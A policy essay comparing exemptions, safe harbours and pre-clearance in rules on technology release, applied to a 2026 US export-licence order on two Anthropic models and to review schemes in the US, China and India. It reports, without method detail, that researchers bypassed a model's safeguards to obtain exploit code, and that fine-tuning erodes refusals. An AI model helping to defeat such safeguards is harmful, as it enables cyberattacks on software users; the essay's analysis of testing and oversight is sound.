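# Exemptions, safe harbours and pre-clearance in rules that restrict the release of technology

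## What do exemptions, safe harbours and pre-clearance each do?

Governments restrict the release of many technologies, including medicines, pesticides, encryption software, drones, genetically modified crops and, more recently, some artificial intelligence models. Nearly every such rule has provisions that allow some releases, and most of these provisions are exemptions, safe harbours or pre-clearance. An exemption takes a person, product or activity outside a rule that would otherwise apply. A safe harbour is a promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not be punished, or will count as lawful. Pre-clearance is a review, mandatory or voluntary, that a maker completes before releasing a product.

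### What each one does to a plain ban

An exemption takes some people or activities outside a rule. If a rule bans everyone except hospitals from releasing product X, a hospital can release it without filing anything or asking permission. The regulator also loses its control over hospitals under that rule. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of US permitting law, points out that an agency cannot bring an individual activity back into the programme if it fits an exemption.

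A safe harbour changes the legal consequence of conduct without changing the rule's boundary. *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2026) quotes Black's Law Dictionary, which defines one as a provision "that affords protection from liability or penalty". Someone who relies on a safe harbour normally has to show, after somebody has complained, that they met its conditions.

Conduct outside a safe harbour is banned if the underlying rule is a flat ban. If the rule is a looser duty, the conduct may still be lawful and only lack the safe harbour's guarantee. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025), an account of research by the legal scholar Susan Morse, gives the example of E-Verify, a US government database of people entitled to work. An employer who checks a new hire there faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. An employer who looks at a green card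 instead breaks no law but lacks that guarantee.

In *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, Morse (2025) argues that intermediaries such as employers and schools tend to treat the limits of a safe harbour as the limits of what the law allows, which harms people who fall outside it. Her most striking example is from Texas, where in 2004 the state education agency told school districts that their special education policy would raise no audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, although the agency never ordered anyone to turn a child away.

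Pre-clearance requires a maker to satisfy a reviewer before release, as with a new drug. This shifts the burden of proof, because under ordinary liability law the maker releases first and whoever objects must prove harm afterwards. The strict form is a licence requirement, which bans an activity unless an authority has permitted it. Biber and Ruhl describe a spectrum of permits between full exemption and full prohibition. At one end, a general permit lets everyone in a category proceed until the agency objects ("permitted until prohibited"). At the other, a specific permit requires each applicant to submit a file and wait ("prohibited until permitted"). With a notice of intent, which falls somewhere in the middle, the applicant tells the agency what it plans and goes ahead unless the agency moves to stop it. A licence exception, a standing permission written into the rules, is close to a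 general permit.

Statutes use these words loosely. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from the body that advises US agencies on procedure, notes that "waiver" and "exemption" mean different things at different agencies. The US Administrative Procedure Act even counts a "statutory exemption" as a kind of licence. So it is safer to judge a provision by how it works than by its label.

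### Six features

Six features are enough to describe any of these mechanisms. The table gives the usual form of each.

| Feature | Exemption | Safe harbour | Pre-clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People, products or uses that the rule describes | Anyone whose conduct meets the conditions | Anyone who applies and passes |
| Who decides | The user, by reading the rule | The user first; a regulator or court after a challenge | An authority |
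| Before or after release | Before, with no outside check | After, if at all | Before |
| Default on silence | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead, at the user's risk | Varies: release may go ahead, or stays barred |
| Conditions attached | Often none beyond qualifying | The whole substance of the promise | Often many, fitted to the product |
| How it is withdrawn | Lawmakers or the agency amend the rule | They amend the rule; a user who breaks the conditions loses cover | The authority suspends or revokes the permission |

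Many provisions depart from the usual form. An exemption, for example, can name its beneficiaries. The US Commerce Department had placed a licence requirement on two models made by the AI company Anthropic. In June 2026 it lifted the requirement on one of them for organisations listed in an annex to a letter, which is quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Naming beneficiaries gives tight control but invites suspicion of favouritism. ACUS warns that excusing some parties and not others can create actual or apparent bias, and recommends published standards, a stated duration and written reasons.

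The default on silence is the outcome that applies if the deadline passes and the agency has not replied. It deserves more attention than it usually gets, because in an understaffed agency it can settle most cases. Withdrawing permission can also be difficult. Biber and Ruhl observe that when a general permit has no reporting duty, the agency does not know who is using it, and therefore whom to stop.

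### The AI vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, but every law defines the category differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier only if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

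Legislators rarely write either test into law, because performance is awkward to measure and companies want to know in advance whether a rule covers them. They instead use proxies such as revenue, spending or training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Brundage and colleagues think compute is an unreliable proxy if a law counts only the initial "pre-training" stage. Developers now get more of a model's ability from a later stage, reinforcement learning, and from extra computing when the model runs.

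A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. Most companies keep them on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term the same way. Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the leading ones would fall within a one-year definition of the frontier.

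Fine-tuning matters to release rules because it can unintentionally undo a model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's trained refusals. It adds that once the weights are released, the developer largely loses the ability to apply safeguards at the point of use. An authority can still revoke permission to distribute an open-weight model, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

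Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The developer's own staff or outsiders may do it, but only the outsiders need legal protection.

### Two kinds of error

Anyone who decides on a release can make the mistake of letting a harmful one through or of stopping or delaying a harmless one. A stricter rule makes the first mistake less common and the second more common.

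According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), the best policy is to release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L, where L is the harm of releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm of a needless delay. If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a needless delay and starts with even odds, the tests must lower those odds by a factor of 100 before the model may be released.

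Kaur calculates how many fixed test prompts a regulator would need to distinguish a model with a worrying rate of harmful answers from one with half that rate, if the model gives no harmful answers during the test. The regulator would need 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would get through a 520-prompt suite with no harmful answers 59% of the time. These calculations use assumed rates and treat every prompt as an independent trial. Real test suites contain groups of near-identical prompts, so the true requirement is higher.

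For rare and grave harms, then, a regulator who demands statistical proof from fixed tests of feasible size is in effect refusing permission. Skilled red teaming can provide stronger evidence. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented rates, an attack campaign succeeds nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against an acceptable one. If three independent campaigns all failed, the evidence would more than meet the hundredfold standard. Good testers are therefore very valuable to a review system, and a rule that keeps them away from the model makes both errors more common.

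### Why rules have exemptions at all

One reason to grant exemptions even when the danger is real is that reviewers are scarce. The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* notes that US authorities issue millions of permits, and they could not do so if each one took a full investigation. In frontier AI, very few people have the needed expertise. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, another evaluator, has 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest triage, in which technically competent regulators grant exemptions quickly so that they can focus on the risky cases.

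As a rule of thumb, Biber and Ruhl suggest spending that attention on case-by-case review when the potential harm is high and varies a great deal between cases. When harm is low and the cases are alike, a general permit does nearly as well at much lower cost. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), two environmental lawyers and a professor of business law, accept this in theory but reply in *General Permits* that agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse general permits in practice. Biber and Ruhl partly concede the point, since they warn that political resistance can turn general permits into a way of quietly lowering standards.

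Some safety knowledge comes only from doing the restricted activity. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data, which made the model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than standard later-stage methods did. It also cites red-team results showing that the best techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Researchers had to train or attack models to learn this, and a ban with no research exemption would have stopped that work along with the products.

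Much of the cost of a permit is fixed (finding out which rules apply, compiling the file, paying the lawyers), and Biber and Ruhl observe that fixed costs weigh most on small actors. They cite a 2000 study by Thomas Dean and Robert Brown, which found that firms in industrial areas with heavier regulatory burdens were larger on average. This is consistent with regulation keeping small firms out, but does not prove it. For AI, Brundage and colleagues offer only a prediction that small startups unable to undergo even a light audit "might forgo launching products".

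### One model, four holders

A hypothetical case shows how differently the three mechanisms affect people who hold the same model. A large laboratory has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It has sent copies, under contract, to a university group, an outside tester who works alone, and a company with ten employees. A new law then forbids anyone to give a copy of the model, or access to it, to anyone outside their own organisation.

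All four want to do just that, so the ban on its own would stop them all. The university group has fine-tuned the model and wants to post the weights with its paper so that others can repeat the experiment. The tester has found a way to remove the model's refusals and wants two colleagues elsewhere to confirm it. The company has built a tool that checks small shops' websites for security holes. The laboratory wants to sell access to everybody.

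Now lawmakers add two exemptions, one for non-commercial research and one for organisations with fewer than 50 staff. The university group may post its weights, which gives the public the model's full abilities, just as a release by the laboratory would. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the research exemption to work with no public release, but then readers of the paper could no longer check it. The tester charges fees, so the research exemption probably does not cover her. She happens to qualify under the size exemption, but a colleague doing the same job at a 300-person security firm does not. The ten-person company is also exempt and may sell. It would not be exempt if the size threshold counted training compute instead of staff, because its model is the same as the laboratory's and took as much compute to train. The laboratory remains under the ban and has an obvious incentive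 to sell through small partners.

Suppose that lawmakers instead write a safe harbour for good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and report flaws, with care to avoid harm. To qualify, a tester must limit access to named people and tell the developer before publishing. This gives the tester what she needs, provided she keeps records to prove she complied. Her cloud provider may still turn her away if its lawyers treat the safe harbour as a limit, as Texas school districts treated the 8.5% figure. The university group is protected when it runs experiments, but not when it posts the weights. The safe harbour doesn't help the company or the laboratory, but both could use a second one for sellers who meet a published safety standard. The laboratory already employs people who can write the documentation.

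Under pre-clearance, everyone files and waits 90 days. If a filing costs $300,000 to prepare, that is $100 per employee for a laboratory with 3,000 staff and $30,000 per employee for the company, which also pays three months of wages with no sales. The university group may have to file again for every fine-tuned version. The flaw the tester found stays open and unconfirmed during the 90 days.

Suppose the agency is short of reviewers and day 90 passes without a decision. If the rules then allow release, all four go ahead without review, including the laboratory with its millions of customers. If the rules bar release until the agency decides, all four keep waiting. The laboratory has income from its other products, but the company may not survive. If the agency clears all four and discovers six months later that it was wrong, the laboratory can switch off access the same day, but the university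 group cannot recall weights that are already on thousands of hard drives.

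## What happened when two AI models needed a licence in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The requirement had no exemptions and lasted 18 days. Anthropic responded by shutting down both models for everyone, including Americans.

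### Eighteen days

Fortune (2026) reports that in April Anthropic shared the first Mythos model with only a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model's ability to find security flaws made wider distribution too risky. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its vetted-access programme for defensive security work.

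Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign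 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic protested the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. It also pointed out that the US government had helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards before launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. That review was voluntary and carried no safe harbour, so it did not protect Anthropic from the directive three days after the release.

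On 26 June a second letter allowed more than 100 listed US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement until 30 June, when a third letter lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

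Lutnick tied the lifting of the licence requirement to three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Commerce may bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The analysis adds that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

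In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power and staff for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

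The government had restricted foreigners, but it eventually accepted a stronger safeguard for all users and closer cooperation from the company. None of the published terms relates to nationality, and foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same terms as Americans. This suggests that nationality was never the main concern. The order had to be about recipients because it was made under export law, which restricts who may receive a thing.

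### The government's case for acting fast

The administration published no technical evidence, so its case has to be reconstructed from statements by officials and their allies. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that someone could defeat Fable 5's safeguards and get something close to a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export control as a last resort when it refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

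There are good arguments for this. Anthropic had called the Mythos models too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose from a shutdown, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Once a bypass circulates, attackers can use it within hours, whereas a proposed rule takes months. Because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controls, the government could stop access first and investigate afterwards, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

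The case holds only if the bypass gave attackers something new. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, removing Fable 5 took nothing away from attackers, but Anthropic had an interest in that result. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This is Anthropic's account of their view, though Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

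Even if the alarm was justified, the government had few options between doing nothing and a worldwide ban. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies. For instance, an order to block the reported behaviour within a few days would have addressed Amazon's finding directly. Anthropic had that fix ready in under three weeks, but it was under the pressure of a shutdown and had reportedly turned down a milder request.

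### How a letter can create a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once. An agency that wants to control a new kind of product normally proposes a rule, takes comments and publishes the result, but an "is informed" letter requires none of these steps. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

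Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which implement that Act, let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for that worry, but calls it unprecedented to use this ground against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

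Four members of Congress raised similar doubts with Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for such controls, whether other available models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

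The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a firm in Seattle gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer, the law treats that as an export to Canada, even if the code never leaves the building. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the rule would not cover an engineer with a green card.

### Is a model's answer an export?

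The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Whether Anthropic releases anything when a model answers a prompt is disputed, and depends on what counts as the controlled technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes three candidates: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, since anyone who has them can run the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would apply to the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.

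The law looks much less favourable to Commerce on access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reviews the precedents. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, and sees neither weights nor source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS likewise decided that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Many lawyers read this as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

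Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can, with effort, work back from object code (the finished program that a computer runs) to something like the source code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. If the rule doesn't cover object code despite that risk, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should bring access to a model under it.

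A more inventive theory is that the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might qualify. This theory avoids the difficulty over "release", because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disagreed about.

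Anthropic had another possible defence in the exclusion for published software, which takes widely disseminated software outside the regulations. This works better as an alternative to the argument about access than alongside it, because a user who receives no software cannot have had it disseminated to them. If an answer transfers no software, Commerce has no export to license. If it does transfer the software, Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to a very large number of people, which begins to look like publication. The publication argument would not help Mythos 5, which only a few partners had. Oddly, a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has a better claim to the exclusion than one that keeps them private.

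On balance, Commerce had a reasonable case for restricting access by foreign employees who handle model weights, but a weak one for restricting ordinary customers. Even so, employees were among the first people whose access it restored.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion, a US start-up that makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped its claims, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The government can therefore still use the legal theory behind the letter against another company, and a short-lived order may well end before a judge can rule on it.

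### Exemptions that came after the ban

On 12 June, the only way to get the models cleared was to apply for a licence. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply but set no standard for approval, and the models stayed barred until Commerce decided otherwise. Applying might have worked for a handful of foreign partners, but not for a consumer product that, by Anthropic's count, had gone to hundreds of millions of people. Sellers of some other controlled technologies, especially encryption, can rely on standing licence exceptions, but the letter offered none for access to a model.

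American citizens did not need a licence to use Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. Each foreign user it missed could have led to a penalty, so Anthropic was not being overcautious, unlike the Texas school districts. Any rule that depends on a fact about the user will close a service to everyone if the provider cannot check that fact and has no time to set up a way to do so. A grace period of a few weeks to set up nationality checks would have helped, although the bypass would have stayed open during that time.

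The government would have given up little by granting two narrower exemptions. The first, for Anthropic's foreign employees, would have kept them available to work on the flaw. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that the order might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it. The second, for existing Glasswing partners, would have left Mythos 5 with organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, and the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards in any case. Commerce granted the first exemption two weeks later and the second only in part, for American organisations.

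It granted the second only to organisations named on a list. An exemption for a category, such as operators of critical infrastructure, would have let any hospital or power company work out from the letter whether it qualified. Axios quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

Naming organisations individually has advantages in an emergency, because nobody has to draft a definition and officials can exclude an organisation they distrust. According to Semafor, the government worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A category broad enough to include American utilities might also have included that company.

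The drawback is that any list of names invites suspicion of favouritism, and here there were grounds for it. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June order. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. After a government request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No public evidence shows that Commerce chose the names on its list for political reasons, but it published no criteria that would let anyone check. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies would end up "competing for political favors".

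The government also stayed involved in choosing users after the licence requirement ended. When the controls were lifted on 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on which further Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, would get Mythos 5. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, he replied, "They've done what we asked." That is reassuring for Anthropic, but other developers can learn very little from it about how to avoid a letter. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the first letter, had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

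### Who lost access, and what it cost them

Security teams complained first and loudest. Companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that defenders were running out of time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI, and that the restriction left them even less. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick on 14 June asking him to lift the order. Nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

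The loss of access is well documented, but nobody has published a count of flaws that went unpatched during the 18 days, or traced a break-in to the shutdown. Defenders could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and rival models. If Anthropic is right that those models could do everything in the Amazon report, they could also do part of the defenders' work, though not the part for which companies had wanted Mythos. Even after the shutdown, the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and people who repair software are especially likely to make such requests.

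The order explicitly barred foreign staff from using the models, both at Anthropic and at every customer. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including indirectly through internal tools that send requests to Anthropic without the user noticing. Gloster pointed out that security companies rely on staff from all over the world and that a blunt restriction could split their teams. Because Anthropic shut off access for everyone, few employers had to separate staff by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, only foreign staff would have lost access.

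Legion's complaint is the most detailed account of harm to a small company. Legion had built its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's description of the damage as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Plaintiffs who want an urgent order have to claim irreparable harm, and no court tested the claim. Still, a start-up with one main tool is more exposed than a large company with contracts for several, and the government gave customers no warning. Spencer Fane's lawyers add that many contracts did not provide for an 18-day interruption, which was too long for the credits that cover a brief outage but too short to justify ending the agreement.

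University users hardly appear in the public record. The four members of Congress listed researchers among those who had come to rely on frontier models, but gave no example of an interrupted project, and published accounts of the 26 June list mention companies and government agencies. The export rules exclude fundamental research, but the exclusion is meant for results that scientists intend to publish, which a commercial model is not. If the licence requirement had lasted and Anthropic had begun to check nationality, a university laboratory would have had to find out which of its doctoral students were citizens or permanent residents before letting any of them use the model.

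## How does government review before release work in the United States, China and India?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review for models like Anthropic's, which the Commerce Department restricted ten days later. Several 2026 proposals in the US Congress would let an official or a judge halt a frontier model, but none had become law by the start of December. China requires a review before a generative AI service opens to the public. India told companies in March 2024 to get permission for untested models, but dropped the demand two weeks later.

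### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), limits review to models' cyber abilities. The review would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The order first requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability within 60 days. The Director of the NSA then decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to tailor a model's training to the test. However, developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered, which they could work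 out themselves if the threshold were based on training compute.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A May draft of the order allowed 90 days. The review period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order sets no minimum interval between the two releases. It also sets no standard that a model must meet, and contains no instructions for reviewers who find something alarming. If the government hasn't responded by the end of the 30 days, the developer may go ahead with the release to partners.

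The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and another section of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help with access. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no way to apply, so a university group or an independent tester would need a developer or an official to nominate it.

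The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause stops officials from treating the section it appears in as a source of licensing power, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. So Commerce did not break the order's wording when it used export law against Anthropic. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer anyway, because the order creates no rights against the government.

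Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had already given a federal standards agency their major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new scheme added the NSA's designation, the 30-day period and the joint choice of partners. The Research Service also notes that a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

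### The unpublished framework of August

Under the order, agencies were to work out the details with developers in a framework due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Several senators have written to the administration for details.

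The secrecy matters most to companies that have no contact with officials. OpenAI can ask what the government expects, but a start-up about to train its first large model has no public document to plan from.

Critics from different political camps call the arrangement licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the charge on 26 June, before the framework existed, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* repeated it in August. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the most detailed case, based on the June restrictions on Anthropic and on OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the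 administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

The counterargument is that OpenAI voluntarily agreed to a request, faced no penalty for refusing, and received approval for the broad release after 12 days. The Congressional Research Service also says the order stops short of formal licensing.

Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement, so only OpenAI's case is in dispute. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product overnight with a letter, so the government's request would have been hard to refuse.

 

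Both episodes, however, came before August, so they show what the government was willing to do without a framework but little about how the framework works. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer refused a review, or released a model against officials' wishes, after the framework took effect. If nothing happened to that developer, the scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as in name. The Center for American Progress cites no such case. Public evidence indicates that the government controlled two releases in June and July, by order or by pressure, but outsiders cannot tell whether it still controls releases.

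A formal licence would at least have a published standard, and a company could challenge a refusal. The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power of this kind. It objects to a power without disclosure, judicial review or a role for Congress.

### China: no public launch without a filing

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China.

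The developer first tests its own model. Under a technical standard from February 2024, it must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". It must ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

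The developer sends its results and supporting documents to the regulator's provincial office. That office checks the file, tests the model and passes the case to the national office, which decides whether to accept the filing. The Interim Measures set no deadline for this decision, and the developer cannot launch the service until the filing is accepted. The procedure therefore works like a licence, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record.

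By the end of 2024 the regulator had counted 302 completed filings, 238 of them from that year. Another 105 products had used a simpler local registration, which is open to companies building on a model that has already been through the full process. The system can therefore handle hundreds of services, though these figures leave out how many applicants failed, gave up or waited for months.

The test suits the regulator's main worry, forbidden content that turns up often, but it is poor at detecting rare and grave harms. A model can pass while giving unacceptable answers to one question in ten, and Kaur calculates that a test of 1,000 questions is far too small to reliably detect a harm that appears once in 10,000 answers.

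The Interim Measures do not apply to universities, research institutes and companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, fine-tune it and attack its safeguards without filing anything, but it loses the exemption if it puts a demonstration on a public website. Because the exemption is so broad, these rules do not require anyone to review a dangerous model while its developer uses it internally. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review before the first outside partners get access.

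Small developers gain from the simpler registration, but it limits their choice of model. The 2024 standard required providers that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that had completed a filing, which ruled out most foreign models.

### India: two weeks of asking permission

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to report their compliance within 15 days. The ministry acted shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot angered officials with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

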